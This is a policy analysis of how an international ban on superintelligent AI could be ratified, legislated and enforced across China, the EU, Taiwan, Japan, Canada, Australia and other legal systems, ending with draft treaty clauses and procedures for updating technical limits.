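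Supporters of a treaty can answer that China enforces its top priorities with unusual speed. Cai quotes Deng Xiaoping's claim that a central decision is "promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters". In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares. The case shows that Chinese regulators have little independence but can quickly halt a powerful company when the leadership agrees.

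China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent, because mining also uses warehouses full of chips that consume a lot of power. The central government announced the crackdown in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% that month to zero in July, then rebounded to about 22% in September. The researchers suspected that some miners had kept operating and disguised their locations. A large AI training run would be harder to hide than scattered mining machines, since its chips need fast connections to one another. But the MIRI draft also bans unregistered clusters of a few dozen chips, which could be hidden in much the same way as mining machines. China would probably close its large AI sites quickly but spend years looking for the small ones.

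### Could outsiders check the state and the army?

Fast enforcement against companies would not reassure the United States if it suspected the Chinese government itself of breaking the ban. China's armed forces answer to the Party-controlled Central Military Commission, not the State Council, so a State Council regulation on data centres might not cover military sites. China could cover them with a statute that names the armed forces, or with a joint regulation from the State Council and the Commission, like the one they issued on arms exports in 1997.

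China's record on international inspections is only partly encouraging. It has hosted hundreds of visits by chemical weapons inspectors, but its agreement with the IAEA covers only the civilian nuclear facilities it chooses to offer. The United States has a similar arrangement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets both countries keep nuclear weapons. An ASI ban would need much broader inspections, since a secret military project would be just as dangerous as a commercial one.

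A whistleblower in China could face life imprisonment. Article 111 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to give state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation, and an engineer who told the treaty's technical body about a secret cluster could be guilty of it. China would have to exempt such reports, and even then few engineers would trust the exemption until someone had used it safely. To detect violations in China, other countries would therefore depend more on satellites, chip records and spies than they would in a country with independent courts and newspapers.

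The Party can also stop a project by privately telling a company's managers to end it. This may be effective, but a foreign government cannot easily tell whether a secret order was to stop or to continue. A treaty should therefore require every member country to publish its implementing laws and name the agency responsible, even where a private instruction would be quicker.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

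China officially supports human control of AI but also defends every country's right to develop it. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. That objection could apply to the MIRI draft, which would withhold chips from countries that refuse to join, though China might object less to a group it helped lead.

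The 2023 law on foreign relations could also both help and hinder a ban. Article 20 commits China to arms control and non-proliferation, which would help its diplomats justify a ban. Under Article 4, China opposes the use or threat of force in international relations, so the MIRI draft's clause on attacking ASI projects would be hard for it to accept. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask to remove that clause, particularly since Chinese data centres would be among the most likely targets.

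Some senior Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These scholars do not speak for the state, but Xue has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance. This red line resembles the British bill's ban on automated AI research, so negotiators might agree on that prohibition sooner than on a definition of superintelligence.

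## How would the European Union and its member states adopt and enforce a ban?

No single institution could commit the European Union to an ASI ban the way the Communist Party could commit China, because a ban would need powers that are split between the Union and its 27 member states. The member states have given the Union control of trade policy and much of the power to regulate their single market, but they have kept control of their armies, their intelligence services and most criminal law.

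| Treaty duty | Who has the power | Likely instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips and chip-making machines from outsiders | The Union makes the rules and member states issue licences | EU export-control regulation |
| Keep ASI off the market | The Union | AI Act |
| Stop companies from training forbidden models | Probably the Union | An amended AI Act or a new regulation |
| Imprison offenders | Member states, though the Union can set minimum standards | National criminal codes |
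| Stop and inspect military projects | Member states | National statutes |

### Why the Union and its members would both sign

The EU has already joined one AI treaty without its member states. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member countries, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature. National ministers, meeting as the Council of the European Union, approved it for the EU alone in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). They reasoned that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and that only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect its existing rules.

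That reasoning worked because the convention leaves out national security. It also excludes defence and most research on systems not yet in use, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). An ASI ban with the same exclusions would let a defence ministry build systems that companies could not. If the ban covered military projects, it would enter an area that the EU's founding treaties leave to each member state. The Union and its members would then probably have to join the treaty together, as a "mixed agreement". This is uncertain because the ministers' decision leaves the division of powers over future AI treaties to be assessed case by case.

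Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Union is not a party to either. If an ASI treaty had the same rule, the Union could authorise its member states to make commitments on its behalf about trade and the single market.

### How the Union joins a treaty

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the Union joins international agreements. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommends opening talks. The Council, made up of national ministers, authorises the talks and later the signature. The European Parliament can then accept or reject the text but not amend it, and the Council makes the final decision.

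For the Union to join a treaty, the Council usually needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. The vote must be unanimous if the treaty covers a subject on which the Union's own decisions require unanimity, such as most foreign and security policy. If the treaty's clauses on sanctions or the use of force brought it under that rule, one government could stop the Union from joining.

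The AI convention moved slowly through the EU, even though no national parliament had to ratify it. The Commission asked for permission to negotiate in August 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026). The Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council finished the process in April, more than nineteen months after the Union signed.

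The Union can move faster when governments want it to. It ratified the Paris climate agreement in October 2016, the day after the Parliament consented and less than ten months after negotiators had adopted the text. Only seven member states were ready to ratify with it, and the others followed later.

### Twenty-seven ratifications

Each member state must also complete its own procedure for a mixed agreement, and any one of them can cause a long delay. In 2016 Dutch voters rejected the Union's association agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum. The Netherlands ratified it only after EU leaders adopted a decision addressing the voters' main concerns, and the agreement entered into force more than three years after it was signed. Belgium needs the consent of regional parliaments for many treaties, and in 2016 Wallonia, a region of fewer than four million people, briefly delayed CETA,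 the Union's trade agreement with Canada. Nine years after CETA was signed, about ten member states had not ratified it.

In Opinion 1/19 (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Council may conclude a mixed agreement without waiting for every member state to agree to join. The agreement then binds all 27 states in the areas that the Union controls. If Ireland, which hosts many large data centres, failed to ratify an ASI ban, it would still have to enforce the Union's rules on chips and products, but it would not have agreed to open government sites to inspectors.

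The Union could shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The Council can authorise this for the parts within the Union's powers. The tariff cuts in CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, have applied since September 2017, but its investment tribunal has not started work because that part also needs the member states' consent. Under an ASI treaty, the Union could begin with export bans and market rules while military inspections waited for national parliaments to approve them.

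Provisional application is also easier to leave than a ratified treaty. When Germany's Constitutional Court refused to block CETA's provisional application in 2016, one of its conditions was that Germany could end its participation on its own.

### Could the AI Act carry the ban?

The AI Act applies directly in every member state and covers foreign companies that sell AI there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Using the Act to enforce a ban would spare 27 parliaments from writing separate rules for companies. But the head of the campaign group PauseAI told members of the European Parliament that the Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to ASI, according to the group's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

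Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids companies to sell, put into service or use AI systems for certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. A company that violates it faces an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not provide for prison sentences. If legislators added ASI to Article 5, a company could not run an ASI in the EU even for its own purposes. It could still train one, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before release.

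The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to a limit on training. They presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to continue training, and can dispute the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its size suggests.

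The Commission can change this threshold without new legislation. A change normally takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, so a thirty-day emergency limit under the MIRI draft could expire before the change took effect. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a dangerous model from the European market and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Its AI Office is small for supervising data centres across a continent. It had just over 140 staff in 2026, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

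Amending the exemption for development would close the largest gap, but it might exceed the Union's powers. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws so that the single market works. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did not help the single market work. In *Swedish Match* (2004), it upheld a ban on selling a type of oral tobacco because differing national rules were obstructing trade.

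A ban on selling ASI looks like the second case. A ban on training a model that its developer never intends to sell is closer to the first. The Union's lawyers could argue that if France banned large training runs and Ireland allowed them, companies would move to Ireland, which would distort competition. The argument is good, but the Court has never ruled on anything similar. If it failed, the Union could fall back on a clause that lets it act where the treaties give it no specific power, but every government would have to agree.

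Even an amended Act could not cover everything. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including those that private contractors build. The Union can require member states to criminalise serious breaches of its harmonised rules, but passing those laws takes time. A 2024 directive on environmental crime gave member states two years.

### How the Union added its newest prohibition

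The ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, shows how quickly the AI Act can change. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), but its proposal did not include this ban. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, thought existing laws already partly addressed the problem, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*.

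National governments already wanted the ban, and MEPs backed it too in a draft dated 11 March 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*). A week later, two parliamentary committees approved the amended bill by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). The Council approved it on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*), and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December, and breaches carry the Act's highest fines (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

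The ban took effect less than nine months after the MEPs' draft. But legislators had attached it to a bill that was already in progress, and almost nobody defended the apps. Even the Greens and the Left, who opposed reopening the AI Act, welcomed the ban, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The original Act took more than three years. A separate proposal on AI liability never became law, because national governments resisted it and the Commission withdrew it.

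An ASI ban would have far more opponents than the nudification ban. It would also have to cover development, while the nudification ban, like the rest of Article 5, covers only sale, putting into service and use. Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but the nudification case is encouraging because it shows that once the Commission has made a proposal, the Parliament and the Council can add a prohibition it did not ask for.

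### Three national systems

In a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states join, the parts that fall within the EU's powers become EU law and prevail over national statutes in every member state. How the rest takes effect, including provisions on military projects and prison sentences, depends on each member state's constitution.

| | Netherlands | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
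| How parliament approves a treaty | By statute, or by silence if neither house asks for a vote within 30 days | By statute | By statute for most important treaties |
| Rank of the treaty | Above statutes, if courts can apply it directly | Equal to a federal statute | Above statutes, if the other side also applies it |
| Freedom of research in the constitution | Not mentioned | Explicit | Not explicit |

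Dutch courts can enforce even a fairly general treaty clause. In 2014 the Netherlands' Supreme Court refused to apply an exemption that let customers smoke in small cafés without staff. It held that the exemption conflicted with the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires effective protection from smoke in indoor public places. If the Dutch government exempted a data centre from an ASI treaty, a campaign group could try the same argument. Prosecutors would still need a statute to bring charges, as in other countries.

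The Netherlands matters most because ASML is Dutch. EU regulations set common export rules but let a member state control exports of additional items for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used this power in 2023 to require licences for more of ASML's machines, through a ministerial regulation rather than a new statute. It could similarly refuse licences for exports to countries outside an ASI treaty. But a sale to a chip factory in Dresden is not an export, because goods move freely inside the single market. The MIRI draft's approval rule would cover that sale, so the Union or the Netherlands would need a new rule for sales within the EU.

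In Germany, a later statute can override a treaty, as the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2015 in a case about a tax agreement with Turkey. Germany would then be in breach of international law, but its courts would apply the later statute. The Court can also delay ratification. Germany signed an agreement on a European patent court in 2013, but in 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the statute approving it. The agreement transferred judicial powers, so the statute needed a two-thirds majority, which it had not received. Parliament had to vote again, and Germany ratified the agreement in 2023.

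Article 55 of the French Constitution ranks treaties above statutes only if the other party also applies them. If China ignored an ASI ban, a French company might argue that the treaty no longer prevailed over French law. That argument would not help much if parliament had also passed a criminal statute, because the statute would remain in force until parliament repealed it.

Inspections could be a bigger problem in France. In 1999 the French Constitutional Council reviewed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court and objected, among other things, to letting the court's prosecutor investigate in France without French officials present. France had to amend its constitution before ratifying the treaty. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting national officials accompany every inspection.

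### Freedom of research

Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of science, research and teaching and lists no grounds on which parliament may restrict it. Courts still allow restrictions that protect other constitutional values, such as human life. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, although they burdened researchers. It gave parliament wide discretion because scientists had not settled the crops' long-term effects. That reasoning would help a government defend limits on AI research before anyone could prove that ASI was dangerous.

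In another case from 2010, a German citizen feared that the particle collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create black holes that could destroy the Earth, and asked the Constitutional Court to make the government intervene. The Court refused to hear the case. It held that a complainant must show a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster, however large the feared harm. Warnings about ASI are better supported, since many leading AI researchers share them, whereas physicists had examined and rejected the fears about CERN. A parliament that chooses to restrict research also needs less proof than a citizen who asks a court to require the restriction.

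The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds member states when they carry out EU law, protects scientific research but allows proportionate limits on it. The Charter itself prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. A ban on training above a fixed limit would probably be proportionate if the danger were as serious as the ban's supporters believe. The MIRI draft's ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research is harder to defend, particularly if officials could extend it to new subjects without explaining why.

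### Rulings by an outside body

The Court of Justice insists on having the final say over what EU law means, a principle it calls the autonomy of EU law. In Opinion 2/13 (2014), it blocked a draft agreement for the Union to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the human rights court in Strasbourg might have had to decide how the Union and its members divide their responsibilities. Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission could ask the Court to review an ASI treaty in the same way. If the Court found a conflict, the Union could not join until negotiators changed the text or the member states amended the EU's founding treaties.

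In Opinion 1/17 (2019), the Court approved CETA's investment tribunal because the tribunal would treat EU law only as a fact, follow the EU courts' reading of it and leave the Union free to choose its own level of public protection. By that standard, an ASI treaty body could rule that a data centre in Frankfurt had exceeded a training limit, but it could not give a binding interpretation of the AI Act or decide whether Germany or the Union was responsible for the breach. The treaty could let the Union name the responsible party, as CETA does.

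Complaints between two member states would also need a special rule. Ireland once took Britain, then an EU member, to an international tribunal over pollution from the Sellafield nuclear site. In the *MOX Plant* case (2006), the Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law by doing so, because the dispute concerned a mixed agreement in an area that EU law covered, so only the Court itself could hear it. France might therefore be unable to use the MIRI draft's complaints procedure to challenge a German company's training run.

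EU courts may be more willing than American ones to apply a treaty body's later decisions. In *Sevince* (1990), the Court of Justice held that national courts could directly apply decisions of a council that the European Community, the Union's predecessor, had set up with Turkey. But the Community had a seat on that council, and the Union would not initially have one on the Executive Council in the MIRI draft, so the Court might well refuse to give the Executive Council's decisions the same effect.

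### What European politicians have proposed

The Commission supports slowing down some frontier research but has not called for a ban. In September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated AI executives' warning that "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning AI that improves itself. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the Union still lacked "clear red lines" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*). In its list of plans, the Commission promises to meet the main frontier companies about supporting their efforts to "pace the frontier" (European Commission, 2026, *State of the Union 2026*). Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

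Some MEPs want a treaty. In a debate on 22 October, the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, objected that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela, answering for the Commission, offered cooperation on evaluation and verification but no treaty.

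On 12 November the Parliament passed a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications. The agreement would be modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and the EU would take a leading role (EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026)). The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026)). The resolution does not bind the Commission or the member states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a looser model than a complete ban because it exempts five nuclear powers and promotes civilian nuclear energy.

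No member government is known to have endorsed a superintelligence ban. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the November declaration in Paris, but it does not contain such a ban.

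## How can one treaty text fit different legal systems?

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it cannot join most treaties because most governments do not recognise it as a state. A treaty that suited the United States, China and the European Union would therefore still leave Taiwan out. The MIRI draft bars countries outside the treaty from having factories that make these chips, so read literally, it would close TSMC's most advanced factories in Taiwan.

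### Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a model

Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after the UN recognised the government in Beijing in 1971 (Defense One, 2020). IAEA inspectors still check its nuclear sites under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement*, 1972).

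The three-way agreement builds on an American supply deal. Since 1955 the United States had sold Taiwan nuclear equipment on condition that Taiwan used it only for peaceful purposes, and had kept the right to check. Under the agreement, the IAEA keeps an inventory of this equipment, the material made with it and the buildings that contain it. The United States suspends its right to check anything on the inventory. If the IAEA can no longer safeguard an item, the item comes off the inventory and the United States regains its right to check it. In 1998 Taiwan accepted stricter inspections through an exchange of letters, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

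A chip agreement could work the same way because TSMC depends on American and Dutch machines. The American and Dutch governments could require Taiwan to admit the treaty's inspectors. If Taiwan refused, they could inspect the factories themselves or stop deliveries. They would not have to recognise Taiwan as a state. A later nuclear agreement, which the White House sent to Congress, is formally between the American Institute in Taiwan and Taiwan's representative office in the United States.

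American influence seems to have done more than IAEA inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan, for example, secretly worked towards a nuclear weapon while the IAEA was inspecting its nuclear facilities. The work ended in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor.

Taiwan would also be very reluctant to admit Chinese officials, who would serve as inspectors alongside Americans under the MIRI draft. Inspectors from other countries would be easier to accept. Taiwan could bring the rules into its own law without joining the treaty. In 2009 it passed a statute giving effect to two UN human rights treaties, although the UN refused to accept Taiwan's ratification of them.

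### Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates

In Japan, the cabinet concludes treaties and the Diet, the national parliament, approves them. If the upper house rejects a treaty or fails to act within thirty days, the lower house's decision stands. Treaties rank above statutes, but prosecutors still need a statute to charge anyone. Japan normally passes the necessary laws before it ratifies a treaty.

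South Korea's National Assembly must consent to treaties that concern security, restrict sovereignty or require legislation. A ratified treaty has the same rank as a statute, but a new crime still needs a statute. The government can fill in the details by decree only within limits the statute sets.

India's cabinet can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, but the treaty does not bind companies until Parliament passes an act. Parliament can pass such an act even on subjects that normally belong to India's states. The bigger obstacle is political. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. India would have the same complaint about a council containing only the United States and China.

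In the United Arab Emirates, the rulers of the seven emirates ratify treaties. Important decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so either can block a treaty. Making something a crime requires a federal law. The financial free zones have their own commercial rules, but federal criminal law still applies there, so a company could not escape a criminal ban by registering in one.

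### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia are both federations with British legal traditions, but a treaty affects their federal parliaments' powers differently. In 1935 Canada's federal parliament passed laws on wages, working hours and weekly rest to carry out international labour treaties. In the *Labour Conventions* case (1937), the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck them down. It held that employment was a provincial matter and that joining a treaty did not give the federal parliament power over it.

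Canada could make it a crime to build ASI, because criminal law is a federal power. Regulating research in detail would be harder. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down parts of a federal law on assisted reproduction because they intruded on the provinces' powers over health care. Quebec, which had challenged the law, did not contest its ban on human cloning. A ban on large training runs resembles the cloning ban, but a licensing system for university laboratories might need the cooperation of ten provinces.

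Australia's Constitution lets the federal parliament make laws on external affairs, which includes carrying out treaties, so a treaty gives parliament more power. When Tasmania wanted to build a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness area on the World Heritage List, the federal parliament passed a law to stop it. The High Court upheld the main ban by four votes to three in the *Tasmanian Dam* case (1983). A law made under this power must be a reasonable way of doing what the treaty requires, so it is easier to defend in court if the treaty sets precise duties rather than general aims.

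### The legal systems compared

All of these jurisdictions need legislation before they can imprison anyone for violating the treaty. In the table, "for crimes" means that some treaty provisions may take effect without a statute, while "for everything" means that companies and researchers have no new duties until the legislature passes a law.

| Jurisdiction | Who approves the treaty | Is a statute needed? | Main constitutional obstacle | What drafters should do |
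|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two thirds of senators present, or both houses of Congress | For crimes and budgets | Free speech and search warrants | Ban specific methods and allow time for a warrant |
| China | The legislature's Standing Committee, after a Party decision | For crimes | The cabinet does not control the army | Name the armed forces |
| Britain | Ministers, unless the Commons keeps objecting | For everything | Ministers cannot change the law by treaty | Require laws before ratification |
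| European Union | National ministers, with the European Parliament's consent | EU legislation, plus national criminal laws | Members control defence, and the EU's court has the final say on EU law | Let the Union and its members divide the duties |
| Netherlands | Parliament, sometimes by silence | For crimes | Courts may apply treaty clauses over statutes | Write exact duties |
| Germany | Parliament, by statute | For crimes | Freedom of research | Tie research limits to protecting life |
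| France | Parliament, by statute | For crimes | Foreign officials acting alone | Let national officials accompany inspectors |
| Taiwan | Its legislature | For crimes | Most states do not recognise it | Add a separate inspection agreement |
| Japan | The Diet | For crimes | Academic freedom | Allow licensed safety research |
| South Korea | The National Assembly | For crimes | Limits on defining crimes by decree | State how far limits may move |
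| India | The cabinet | For everything | Few legal obstacles | Open council seats to more states |
| United Arab Emirates | The seven rulers | For crimes | Abu Dhabi and Dubai can each block a treaty | Cover free zones expressly |
| Canada | The cabinet | For everything | Provincial powers | Define the ban as a crime |
| Australia | The cabinet | For everything | Federal law must fit the treaty | Write specific duties |

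### Clauses on national laws

**Constitutional processes.** The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) tells each party to legislate "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The phrase lets Japan use the Diet and the UAE use its rulers. It could also become an excuse for a government whose parliament votes no, so an ASI treaty should rule that out:

> Each party shall use its own constitutional processes to adopt the laws this treaty requires. Those processes do not excuse a failure to adopt the laws.

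**Minimum offences.** The 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking defines the crime and requires "severe penalties", but lets each country set the sentence. An ASI treaty could do the same:

> Each party shall make it a crime to train a model without the required approval, hide AI chips from inspectors or obstruct an inspection. It shall set penalties severe enough to deter these crimes.

Letting each country set its own prison terms and other penalties can block extradition. European countries will not extradite a suspect who may face execution, and China has the death penalty. The treaty should therefore forbid executing anyone whom another party extradites for crimes under the treaty.

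**Company liability.** Germany does not convict companies of crimes, so a treaty that required criminal liability for companies would conflict with German law. The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials solved this by accepting heavy non-criminal penalties instead. These can be effective. In 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion over its cheating on diesel emissions tests, €995 million of which was to take away its gains. A clause for ASI could read:

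> Each party shall make companies liable for these offences. If its law does not recognise crimes by companies, it shall impose other penalties that deter them equally well.

**Acts abroad.** The CWC requires parties to punish their citizens' crimes abroad but omits companies. Some countries, including China, also refuse to extradite their own citizens. The hijacking convention deals with this by requiring a country that will not extradite a suspect to consider prosecution itself. An ASI treaty could combine the two rules:

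> Each party shall apply these offences to its citizens and companies anywhere in the world, including companies that act through subsidiaries. A party that does not extradite a suspect shall submit the case to its prosecutors.

### Clauses on who is bound

**Federal states.** The World Heritage Convention asks federal governments only to recommend action to their states or provinces on subjects they do not control. That would be too weak for an ASI ban, because one reluctant province could host a forbidden project. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Canada has joined, instead applies to all parts of federal states without exceptions. An ASI treaty should follow it:

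> This treaty applies in every part of a federal state. Before it ratifies, a federal government shall secure any state or provincial laws it needs.

Canada might take longer to join under this rule, but other countries would know that its promise covered Quebec and Alberta.

**Regional organisations.** The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members of a regional organisation meet their consumption limits jointly, if the organisation and all its members have joined the protocol. Pooling makes sense for a cap on a total, such as the number of chips, but not for a limit on each training run, because restraint in Portugal would not make a forbidden run in France any safer.

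For an agreement that both the European Union and its members join, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a better model. Any party may ask whether the Union or a member state is responsible for something. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, both are liable. An ASI treaty would need a shorter deadline:

> A regional organisation shall declare which duties it will carry out for its members. If the organisation and a member do not agree within five days on which of them must answer a complaint, both must answer it.

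This would also keep the treaty body from interpreting the EU's internal rules, which the EU's Court of Justice does not allow outsiders to do.

**Reservations.** A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. The Montreal Protocol allows none, and the CWC allows none to its main articles. Governments can get around such bans with "declarations" that claim only to interpret the text, as the Netherlands did when it defined "human being" in the cloning protocol. The stricter version would be:

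> No party may make a reservation, or a declaration that narrows a definition or limits an inspection.

The US Senate would probably resist a ban on reservations. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it insisted that it had a constitutional right to attach reservations regardless of the treaty's terms. Negotiators would do better to write the exceptions the United States needs, such as time to get a warrant, into the treaty for all parties.

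### Clauses on timing

**Entry into force.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, several have not, including the United States and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and required forty others of any kind. It took effect in less than two years. An ASI ban needs the United States and China, but each further name would give another government a veto. The Montreal Protocol avoided more names by requiring ratifications from countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption. A similar formula could use chips:

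> This treaty enters into force thirty days after ratification by the United States, China and enough other states to cover 95% of the world's known AI chips.

The treaty would have to name whoever does the counting, and chips in Taiwan could count once its inspection agreement was in force.

**Deadlines for legislation.** The CWC set no date for passing national laws, and about a third of its parties still lack some of them. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has been tougher. Its standing committee has recommended that members suspend wildlife trade with countries that failed to pass adequate laws. Chips would give an ASI treaty more leverage than wildlife:

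> Each party shall have its criminal laws, regulator and inspection powers in force when this treaty begins to bind it. Other parties shall not supply AI chips to a party that does not meet this requirement.

The rule would probably delay American ratification, but it would prevent another gap like the eighteen months the United States took to pass its chemical weapons law. The rule would be hard to enforce against China, which makes its own chips.

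### How treaties change their technical limits

Training limits would need frequent changes, and two existing treaties let their members tighten technical rules without a new round of ratifications.

Under the Montreal Protocol, an "adjustment" changes the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers. Proposals are due at least six months before a meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN notifies them. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries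 that ratify it.

Dividing changes into adjustments and amendments would suit an ASI treaty. Lowering the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be an adjustment, while adding a new kind of restriction, such as a limit on how many copies of a model a company may run, would be an amendment. When approving the treaty, a parliament would know which numbers could later change without its consent.

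The CWC also has a fast procedure for technical changes to its annexes, set out in *Article XV Amendments*. Any party can propose a change, and the treaty's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties. An approved change normally binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces it. Some of the rules on challenge inspections are too sensitive for this procedure, so changing them takes a full amendment.

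Even the fast procedure can take more than a year. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok nerve agents on 16 October 2018, after the Salisbury attack. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) records that the Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, but one country objected. The conference approved it that November, and it took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the proposal. A fixed limit on AI training would weaken severalfold in that time.

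An ASI treaty therefore needs shorter deadlines. The MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency limits are fast enough, but afterwards the United States or China can veto them. Negotiators could combine emergency limits with a vote like Montreal's:

> The technical body may lower a limit immediately, for up to 120 days. The lower limit becomes permanent if two thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, approve it within that time. Raising a limit requires an amendment.

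Naming the two powers keeps their veto, which they would almost certainly demand, but gives other countries a vote they lack under the MIRI draft.

### How countries took up the same change

Countries took up the Novichok decision in different ways, which shows how much the method of updating national law matters.

| Country | How it updated its law | When |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Government order | Issued 6 May 2020, effective 7 June |
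| Australia | Regulations | Made 28 May 2020 |
| China | Revised official list | June 2020 |
| United States | Commerce Department rule | 7 January 2021 |
| Canada | The statute referred to the treaty as amended | Automatic, but an outdated copy of the list stayed in the statute until June 2024 |

Singapore and Australia prepared their changes before the deadline (Enviliance, *Singapore adds new substances covered by Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act*; Australia's Federal Register of Legislation, *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Amendment (Annex on Chemicals) Regulations 2020*, 2020). China's industry ministry asked for comments on its new list in January 2020, five months before the deadline (ChemLinked, 2020).

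The American rule came seven months late, although the United States had co-sponsored the change. A 1997 Senate condition requires a report on how any proposed addition would affect American industry. The Commerce Department asked companies for comments in August 2019 and received none, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Few companies have any use for nerve agents, but a proposal to lower the training limit would draw many objections, and probably lawsuits.

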